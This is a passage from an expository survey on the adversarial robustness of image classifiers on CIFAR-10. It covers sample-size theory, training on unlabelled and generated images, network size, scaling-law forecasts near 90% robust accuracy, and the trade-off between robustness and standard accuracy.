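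Overfitting of this kind is not mathematically inevitable. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved that some large networks fit attacked training data almost perfectly and are still robust on new data, provided that the data are good, the classes are well separated and the perturbations are suitably limited. The proof constructs these networks but does not show that training would find them. Shi and colleagues also concluded that some robust generalisation gap is inevitable.

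### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need far more data than standard learning, using two classes simple enough to analyse exactly. Each example has a label $y=\pm1$ and consists of $d$ numbers,

$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma g .$$

The class centre $\theta$ is unknown and has length $\sqrt d$, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The entries of $g$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The noise level is $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$.

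A natural way to learn a classifier is to multiply each of $n$ examples by its label and take the average. This average, $\hat w$, equals $\theta$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each entry. The classifier labels a new example $x$ by the sign of $\hat w\cdot x$.

1. The score $y\,(\hat w\cdot x)$ is correct when positive. Its mean is about $\theta\cdot\theta=d$, and its standard deviation is about $\sigma\|\hat w\|_2$, where $\|\hat w\|_2\approx\sqrt{d\,(1+\sigma^2/n)}$.
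2. With a single training example, the standard deviation is about $\sigma^2\sqrt d=c^2d$. The mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to $d$, so if $c$ is small, one example gives high standard accuracy in any number of dimensions.
3. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|\hat w\|_2$.
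4. The mean score is sure to stay positive if $d>\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|\hat w\|_2$. Solving for the number of examples gives

$$n>\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}=\frac{c^2\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}\,\sqrt d .$$

The noise in $\hat w$ hardly affects standard accuracy because its effects mostly cancel out on a new example. An attacker, however, can exploit every noisy weight at once, as in Goodfellow's argument that many small changes add up. Training on more examples reduces this noise.

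Take $d=3{,}072$, as in CIFAR-10, with every entry of $\theta$ equal to +1 or −1, a noise level of 5 and a budget of 0.5. The formulas then give approximately these accuracies:

| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

No learning method could avoid the need for more data. Schmidt and colleagues drew $\theta$ at random and showed that the best guess at it from $n$ examples has entries of typical size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. If all of them are smaller than $\varepsilon$, an attacker can subtract the best guess from examples of one class and add it to examples of the other. The two classes then look identical to anyone who has seen only the training data, so no classifier trained on that data can do better than chance. This happens whenever $n$ is below a constant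 times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, so for a fixed $\varepsilon$ the number of examples must grow almost as fast as $\sqrt d$. The same perturbation works against every learning method, which may be another reason why attacks transfer between networks.

The square root of 3,072 is about 55, and 55 times the CIFAR-10 training set would be almost 2.8 million images. The theorem doesn't imply that this many would be enough, because the formula also contains $\varepsilon^2$ and constants that nobody knows how to set for photographs. The theorem's model also has two classes instead of ten, separated by a flat boundary. Its noise is independent in all 3,072 directions, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, and estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension are at most 26.

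A small change to the model can remove the need for extra training data to achieve robustness. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed examples whose entries are all exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each entry to the nearer of these values removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and the classifier can then learn from one example. Adding a similar rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST digits it needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are not concentrated near black and white.

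*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the gap between how well robust and ordinary classifiers generalise. Experiments were therefore needed to find out whether more images would help on CIFAR-10.

### Half a million unlabelled photographs

80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, contained many more suitable pictures without reliable labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used them in three steps:

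1. Train a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else. Use it to pick 50,000 new pictures per class, leaving out any close to a test image.
2. Train an ordinary network on the 50,000 labelled images, and let it label the 500,000 new ones.
3. Train a WideResNet-28-10 on all 550,000 images with TRADES.

The new network had a robust accuracy of 62.5% under the strongest attack tested, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES network. Its standard accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. AutoAttack later lowered the new network's robust accuracy to 59.53%, but it also lowered that of TRADES. In tests by Rice and colleagues, the extra pictures raised the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 53.3% to 59.8%.

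Carmon and colleagues also ran ordinary training on the enlarged set, which gave 96.4% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A shortage of images therefore can't explain why ordinary networks fail completely at perturbations of 8/255, although it does limit how much robustness adversarial training can produce.

Pictures labelled by a non-robust network can teach robustness. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into two parts. One measures whether the classifier gets the unmodified image right. The other measures whether its answer stays the same under attack, which can be checked without the correct label.

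In the Gaussian model, even poor labels are enough to learn a robust classifier. If a first classifier labels two thirds of the new examples correctly, the wrong third cancels half of the correct ones in the average. This leaves about a third of the original signal, but the noise keeps shrinking as the learner adds examples. Carmon and colleagues proved that this procedure needs only a constant factor more examples than learning from fully labelled data.

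Adding SVHN's 531,000 extra pictures to the training data raised robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 from 75.3% to 86.4% with their true labels and to 86.0% with labels predicted by a network. On CIFAR-10, 8,000 labelled images plus the 500,000 unlabelled ones gave higher robust accuracy than all 50,000 labelled images alone. The first 100,000 unlabelled images provided about half of the benefit.

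### Images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10

The maintainers of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew the collection because it contained offensive pictures. Researchers at DeepMind then asked how robust a classifier they could train with only the original 50,000 training images. Their best network from 2020, a WideResNet-70-16, had a robust accuracy of 65.87% when trained with extra photographs and 57.14% without them.

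Part of the difference disappeared without any extra images. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, pasted patches of one training image into another and averaged the network's weights over the course of training. Earlier teams had found that such altered images did not help adversarial training, but they did help when combined with weight averaging, and robust accuracy reached 60.07%. Adding images from a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, raised it to 64.20%.

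In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) compared several image generators trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They generated a million images with each, labelled them with an ordinary network that had 95.68% accuracy, and trained a WideResNet-28-10 on the generated and original images together. The WideResNet-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 54.44% when trained without generated images.

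To see what the generators contributed, they took 10,000 pictures from each and found each picture's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other generated pictures. They measured distance using the activations of an image-recognition network, which are only a rough guide to similarity. Ideally, each of the three sets would supply a third of the neighbours. FID is a common measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones overall, and lower is better.

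| Generator | FID | Nearest is a training image | Nearest is a test image | Nearest is generated | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution fitted to each class | 117.62 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.15 | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 60.73% |

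The diffusion model's pictures were as likely to be near a test image as near a training image, so they are not just copies of the training images. Pictures made by blending pairs of training images add little that is new, since their nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time.

Even the first generator in the table helped slightly. It models only the average and spread of the colour values in each class, so its samples are coloured blurs. Gowal and colleagues proved that a network with unlimited capacity doesn't need a realistic generator if three conditions hold: the network that supplies the labels is right on all realistic images, the generator almost never produces an image that fools that network, and the generator can produce every kind of realistic image. Real networks have limited capacity and use some of it to fit unrealistic images, so the quality of the generator matters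 for them.

A generator can put the information in its 50,000 training photographs into a more useful form, though it cannot add any beyond what its designers built in. Adversarial training on the original images covers only the area close to those images, so a large network can do well by memorising them. A generator learns how CIFAR-10 pictures vary and produces new ones that fall between the originals, where memorising doesn't help. The new images are easy to label because ordinary networks are already very accurate on unmodified images. The labels need not be very accurate, since a WideResNet-28-10 still reached a robust accuracy of 58.15% with labels from a network that was only 74.47% accurate.

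With 100 million diffusion images, the WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%, slightly more than the 2020 network had achieved with real additional photographs.

### From one million to fifty million images

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM, again trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. They varied the number of generated images but fixed training at 400 rounds of 50,000 images each. The table gives the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, first at the best checkpoint and then at the end of training.

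| Generated images | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the robust generalisation gap was nearly 60 points by the end of training. With 500,000 generated images, robust overfitting almost disappeared, and increasing the number to 50 million raised robust accuracy by less than two points. As the number of generated images grew, robust accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images, as would be expected if the network could no longer memorise the training images.

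Longer training helped once overfitting was gone. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, extending training from 400 to 2,400 rounds raised robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, doubling the training time lowered even the best checkpoint's robust accuracy, from 54.57% to 53.13%. Wang and colleagues thought the WideResNet-28-10 was too small to make use of all the images. Their WideResNet-70-16, trained on 50 million images, reached the 70.69% listed among the benchmark milestones.

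The quality of the generated pictures also affected robustness. With five denoising steps, EDM's pictures had an FID of 35.54 and gave a robust accuracy of 57.78%. Twenty steps lowered the FID to 1.82 and raised robust accuracy to 63.35%. Beyond 20 steps, both became slightly worse. FID is an imperfect guide to robustness, though, because StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the older diffusion model but produced a less robust network.

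These results are evidence that the sample-size theorem does not explain the low robust accuracy of early CIFAR-10 classifiers. When the best robust accuracy was 47%, Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Their theorem covers every learning method, including one that first fits a generator to the training examples. If the size of the training set had limited robust accuracy to 47%, or even 57%, in the way the theorem describes, training on generated images could not have raised it. The 50,000 photographs contained enough information for at least 70% robust accuracy, but plain adversarial training did not extract it.

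### Diffusion features and web-scale datasets

Diffusion models may be useful for more than generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, February 2026) also uses a diffusion model's internal activations. During adversarial training, the classifier sees an attacked image while a frozen diffusion model processes the original image with a little noise added. An extra term in the loss favors classifier activations that a small additional network can match to those of the diffusion model. The diffusion model isn't needed after training, so classifying an image takes no extra computation.

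The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy without the extra term | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |

Robust accuracy rose by 2.4 points without generated images and by 0.5 to 0.8 points with them. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues took the activations from the same EDM model that generated the images, so the classifier probably learns some of the same information from both. Standard accuracy also rose in every case, by up to 4.6 points for the network trained without generated images.

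The benefit seems to depend on learning to generate images, not just on seeing noisy ones. When the team replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy pictures, robust accuracy with a million generated images was 62.62%, lower than with no extra term. They also found improvements of 0.6 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and 0.7 to 2.1 points on ImageNet at 4/255.

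Nobody has shown that training on far larger collections of real photographs protects against small perturbations through size alone. In their September 2025 tests of ImageNet models, Zimmerli and colleagues compared training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, each tenfold increase in training data lowered the share of successful attacks by about 3.2 percentage points. By their formula, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would reduce the share from about 36% to 23%.

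Those tests used visible changes of unlimited size, so the trend is weak evidence about worst-case changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where half a million extra photographs did not make an ordinary network harder to fool. Careful selection of images also mattered. DINOv2, trained on a curated collection, had the lowest share of successful attacks, 10.3%, slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images. The models with more training data also tended to be larger, so some of the improvement that the formula attributes to data may come from model size.

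## Experiments with larger models, and scaling laws

Larger networks are usually more robust after adversarial training, but increasing network size alone adds only a few percentage points of robust accuracy. The gain is larger when the training set grows too. Scaling laws, which predict accuracy from the size of the network and the training set, suggest that current methods would level off at about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with perfect training images.

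### Why a robust boundary can need a larger network

Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary. For example, suppose class A has points at (0, 0) and (6, 0), class B has a point at (3, 1.5), and an attacker can move each coordinate by at most 1. Without the attacker, a horizontal line at height 0.75 separates the classes. But the attacker can raise the A points to (0, 1) and (6, 1). Any straight boundary that keeps both on the A side also puts their midpoint, (3, 1), on that side, and the attacker can move the B point there. So no straight boundary is robust, but a curved one that dips between the two A points can be, because the squares of permitted changes around the three points don't overlap.

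On MNIST, very small networks learned to classify digits through ordinary training but gave every digit the same label when trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. The table gives test accuracy at 8/255 and average loss on the training images, which were attacked except in ordinary training.

| Training | Network | Unmodified images | One-step attack | PGD | Training loss |
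|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
| One-step | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| One-step | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

A loss of 1.11 corresponds to a typical probability of 33% for the correct label, and a loss of 0.0218 to 98%. The simple network was therefore too small to fit the attacked training images, while the wide one fitted them almost perfectly. Yet the wide network's robust accuracy on the test images was only 2.1 points higher than the simple network's. Its standard accuracy was 7.9 points higher, and the attacker overturned slightly more of its correct answers (48% versus 45%). Once a network can fit the attacked training images, its remaining errors come mostly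 from poor generalisation.

### The law of Bubeck and Sellke

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a lower bound on the size of a network that fits its training data smoothly. The paper measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of ℓ2 change in its input. If this constant is small, a small perturbation can't change the output much.

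Suppose there are $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each, and that the labels contain some unpredictable noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A function $f$ with $p$ parameters fits these labels with a mean squared error of $\sigma^2-\tau$, which is below the noise level, so it must have memorised some of the noise. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

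About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data at all, but keeping the Lipschitz constant small takes about $n\times d$. The proof uses the concentration of high-dimensional data. For labels of +1 and −1, it goes roughly as follows:

1. In a space with concentration, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is nearly constant on almost all inputs. It can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so one of the two has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
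2. If both labels are common, the function fits all $n$ random labels with a probability of at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ different functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$, which is negligible unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

For CIFAR-10, $n\times d$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters, which exceeds this. WideResNet-28-10 has 37 million, about a quarter of $n\times d$, but this only doubles the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant because the bound scales with the square root of the ratio.

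The input dimension may be the wrong number to use. With an intrinsic dimension of 25, close to Pope's highest estimates, the law requires only 1.25 million parameters, far fewer than any of the WideResNets in the benchmark milestones have. Bubeck and Sellke hoped that the law would hold for an effective dimension like this, and showed that it does on certain curved surfaces. They also warned that data confined to a small surface behave as if they had more dimensions. For example, a sphere of radius one half behaves as if it had four times its actual dimension. The estimates of 1.25 million and 154 million differ by a factor of more than 100, and the law's constants are unknown, so we can't use the law to determine whether the usual networks are large enough.

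"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares its law with Mądry's results on MNIST, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If MNIST's effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. The paper calls this comparison highly speculative. For ImageNet, it estimates that robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as robustly trained networks had at the time.

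Even if the estimate for CIFAR-10 were exact, a network of that size would not necessarily be robust on new photographs. Bubeck and Sellke showed that about $n\times d$ parameters are enough to fit the training data perfectly with a smooth function. Their construction stores every training image and puts a smooth bump with the right label around each one, so it gives no useful answer for a photograph far from all the stored ones. The law concerns training error, and they described its relation to robust accuracy on new data as an open problem. Robust accuracy can also rise without added parameters, as it did for WideResNet-70-16, which gained more than 13 points between 2020 and 2023 thanks to generated images and better training.

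The law also doesn't apply to a network that never fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke pointed out that early stopping can so avoid the need for a large network, and saw the experiments by Rice and colleagues as confirmation.

Later proofs show how much the original bound depends on the assumption of concentration. Without this assumption, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a bound of only $\sqrt{n/p}$ for arbitrary data, which 50,000 parameters would satisfy. They also proved a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for networks of any size, but it is 1.004 on CIFAR-10 and rules out nothing. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original bound under a weaker form of concentration, with an extra condition on the network's capacity. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), other researchers have extended the law from squared error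 to the usual classification losses. It is uncertain whether photographs satisfy any of these concentration assumptions.

### Width

Widening a network does not always make it more robust. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) distinguished accuracy from perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under attack, whether or not it is correct. Zhai and colleagues had earlier made a similar distinction.

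They trained 34-layer WideResNets using TRADES, in which a parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises predictions that change under attack. The accuracies below are under PGD attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Width factor | $\lambda$ | Standard accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
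| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

With $\lambda$ at its usual value of 6, wider networks were more accurate but less stable, and increasing the width from 5 to 10 slightly lowered robust accuracy. Tripling $\lambda$ more than made up for this. Earlier teams had underestimated large networks because they reused the $\lambda$ they had tuned on small ones. But even with the best $\lambda$ for each width, going from 5 to 10 raised robust accuracy by only 0.8 points.

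Wu, Chen and colleagues also proved that, for very wide networks that stay close to their initial weights, an upper bound on the gradient grows with the square root of the width. This doesn't contradict Bubeck and Sellke's law, which limits how smooth the best network of a given size can be. Training may find a much less smooth one.

A weak attack can exaggerate the benefit of width. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compared CIFAR-10 networks of the same design whose widths differed by a factor of 16. Under an ordinary PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 1, their accuracies differed by 10.14 points. Correcting the attack for vanishing losses and similar problems reduced the difference to 0.41 points. This was the most extreme case, but the wider networks' robustness was generally overestimated.

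### Better convolutional networks and transformers

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for designs that make better use of a given number of parameters. They trained randomly chosen networks on ImageNet and found that the most robust ones were deeper and narrower than usual. The best ratio of channels to blocks, in all stages but the last, was between 7.5 and 13.5, compared with 32 for a ResNet-50. They also shrank the image more gradually in the early layers, added blocks that reweight the channels, and replaced the usual activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth one.

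They then tested these changes on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The last two columns are for models trained with Wang's method, using a million generated images.

| Network | Parameters | Plain adversarial training | With generated images | Also with the new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 37 million | 48.45% | 61.66% | 65.11% |
| WideResNet-34-12 | 67 million | 49.35% | 62.83% | 65.71% |
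| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50.19% | 65.02% | 66.33% |

Using seven times as many parameters added 1.7 points of robust accuracy with plain adversarial training, and 3.4 points with generated images and the newer training method, so larger networks seem to help more when they have more data to learn from. The new design added 3.5 points on the smallest network and 1.3 on the largest. With 50 million generated images, it raised the largest network's robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 70.69% to 71.07%. More parameters and data can evidently provide much of the same improvement as a better design.

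Vision transformers gained more. Wu and colleagues trained two in 2025, and the smaller one has a third as many parameters as WideResNet-70-16 and needs just over half the computation per image. The first three rows of the table compare networks after 2,000 training rounds, and the last two show the transformers after longer training.

| Network | Training rounds | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
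|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, Peng's design | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Smaller transformer | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Larger transformer | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Smaller transformer | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger transformer | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The larger transformer scored 0.9 points higher than the smaller one, and training it five times as long added another 2.8. Much of its lead over earlier WideResNets therefore comes from longer training. The transformers also depended heavily on generated images. In shorter runs, the smaller transformer's accuracy under PGD rose from 56.85% when trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images to 73.77% when nine tenths of the training images were generated.

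Wu's team checked whether the result came from their use of a different optimiser, the procedure that updates a model's weights. Switching to this optimiser raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by only 0.1 percentage points. Without it, however, the transformer reached only 75.06% standard accuracy, using the optimiser that WideResNets are normally trained with.

### A formula for parameters, images and image quality

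Researchers who want to train more robust networks need to know how to divide computation between network size and the number of training images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. The networks saw almost every image only once. Seven generator settings produced images of different quality, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54 (lower is better). The study used more than 230 training runs and over $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. Each adversarial training step needs about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, because the trainer attacks every image with ten steps of PGD.

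They fitted a formula for the test loss $L$, which combines performance on unmodified and attacked images. With their fitted constants, it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the training set grows. The third stays the same however large both become. Worse images raise this floor and reduce the benefit of adding more of them. A straight line fitted to the trained networks converts the loss to accuracy under PGD, $1.2575-0.7496\,L$.

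Training takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ operations. The formula gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute when $N$ grows as the 0.48 power of compute and $D$ as the 0.52 power. With a hundred times the compute, both should grow roughly tenfold. This holds only for good images. For the worst images (FID 35.54), a simpler analysis gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so extra compute was better used on a larger network than on more of those images.

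By this measure, the previous record holder, Wang's WideResNet-70-16, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, using the same number of operations but more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than Wang's network. Their record network reached 73.71%, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images. Networks somewhat smaller than the optimum are practical too, because halving the size takes only about 10% more training compute for the same loss and makes classification faster.

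### How far to trust the forecast

The formula can be checked on the record network, which was larger than any network used to fit the formula and had five times as many training images. For an FID of 1.65, the formula predicts a loss of 0.695 and an accuracy of 73.6% under PGD. Accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about a point lower, so the forecast is roughly 72.6%, about a point below the measured 73.71%. The forecasts for Wang's network and the one with 79 million parameters are also about a point too low. All three networks trained partly on real CIFAR-10 images, which may explain the difference.

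The next table extends the formula much further, assuming compute is divided optimally between parameters and images. An FID of zero represents an unlimited supply of perfect CIFAR-10 images.

| Training operations | PGD accuracy, FID 1.65 | PGD accuracy, FID 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 73% | 78% |
| $10^{24}$ | 79% | 84% |
| $10^{27}$ | 82% | 87% |
| $10^{30}$ | 83% | 89% |
| No limit | 84% | 90% |

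The bottom right entry is the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report. With images from the best generator in their study, the accuracy predicted by the formula levels off at about 84%. At $10^{21}$ operations, roughly what the record network used, perfect images would add almost as much accuracy as a thousandfold increase in compute.

They estimated that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations even with perfect images, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. According to the formula, the best use of this compute would be to train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images.

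This estimate is very sensitive to the target accuracy. With the published constants, 88% takes about $10^{28}$ operations and 89% takes about $10^{31}$. The formula plateaus at 89.8%, so under it no amount of compute would reach the paper's human average of 90.46%. The estimate supports the conclusion that scaling current methods is impractical, but the exponent of 30 is imprecise.

The plateau is less certain than the forecasts for networks near the current size. The formula has a constant term, so a plateau is built into it. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a power law with no constant term to the lowest losses at each level of compute. For images with an FID of 1.76 and $10^{25}$ operations, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50, while the formula predicts 0.61 and a more complicated version of it predicts 0.63. On the conversion line, these losses correspond to accuracies of 88%,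 80% and 79%. If some attacked images really do look like another class, the loss can't fall to zero and the power law must eventually fail, but the existing networks don't show where.

The conversion from loss to accuracy is an extrapolation too. The best network used to fit the line had an accuracy of about 71% according to the formula, and the forecast extends the line to 90%. The more complicated version, which also fits the worst images, predicts a plateau of 87% for perfect images. An FID of zero is an imperfect stand-in for unlimited new photographs, because a generator that copied the training set would also score close to zero.

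The constants may change with the architecture. The larger vision transformer has about as many parameters as WideResNet-70-16. If each of its 10,000 training rounds contained 50,000 images, as in Wang's experiments, it processed 500 million in total. For a WideResNet of this size, the formula predicts about 72% under AutoAttack, and the transformer reached 74.97%. The formula usually underestimates by about one point, which explains part of the difference. The rest suggests that a better architecture can be more robust than the WideResNet law predicts at the same size, though this result is still far below the predicted plateau.

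### Other scaling studies

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) notes that a 2023 study of adversarial training also concluded that scale alone is not a full solution for image classifiers.

Zimmerli and colleagues tested ImageNet models and found that a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the share of successful attacks by 13.4 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a tenfold increase in training images. These averages do not fully separate the effect of model size from that of training data, and the attacks had no limit on perturbation size.

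*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* comes closer to separating the effects of capacity, compute and data on CIFAR-10. It uses networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which allows a proof that an answer can't change within a given ℓ2 distance. For perturbations of up to 36/255, or about 0.14, each doubling of the training data added about 5 percentage points of provable robust accuracy. Networks with less data were trained for proportionally more passes over it, which kept total compute the same. Increasing compute alone helped much less, and the benefit leveled off.

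The networks were large enough for the existing training set. After 3,000 passes over the training images, without altered copies, one network was provably robust on nearly all of them, even against changes of length 1, but it did much worse on the test images. Far more data might still require larger networks. The constrained layers did not prevent good generalisation either. The same architecture reached 93.2% standard accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% provable robust accuracy with another, but no version achieved both.

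## Whether robustness must cost standard accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unmodified images. Mądry's network classifies 87.14% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary WideResNet on RobustBench. Researchers disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. If it is, ordinary networks are vulnerable partly because they are so accurate, and no training method could maximize both accuracy and robustness in one classifier.

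### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

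The first feature matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the others follows a normal distribution whose mean is shifted very slightly towards the label. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta$.

With $d=3{,}072$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.054$, a single weak feature has the right sign 52.2% of the time. The average of all 3,072 has the same mean, 0.054, but a standard deviation of 0.018. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.108 against the label moves this mean to −0.054, so the average almost always has the wrong sign. The same shift cannot change the sign of the first feature, which starts at +1 or −1.

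| Features the classifier uses | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak ones | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| All, weighted for the best standard accuracy | 99.95% | under 1% |

A cleverer classifier cannot escape the conflict. Consider examples whose first feature is +1 but whose weak features look like those of class −1. Without an attacker, they come mostly from class −1, in the 5% of cases where the first feature is misleading. An attacker can produce identical examples from class +1, in the 95% of cases where the first feature is right. The classifier has to give both the same answer. Answering "+1" gains robust accuracy and costs standard accuracy in a ratio of 95 to 5, and no other choice offers a better ratio. A classifier with a standard error of $\delta$ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most

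$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta .$$

With 96% standard accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%. With 99%, it can be at most 19%.

More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution. But the limit depends on the first feature being imperfect. If $p$ were 100%, a classifier could use that feature alone and lose no accuracy. The relabelling experiments showed that CIFAR-10 photographs contain non-robust features, but nobody knows how accurate a classifier could be without them.

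### Standard error plus boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, the training method behind most of the later records. They started by splitting the errors under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}}=R_{\text{standard}}+R_{\text{boundary}} .$$

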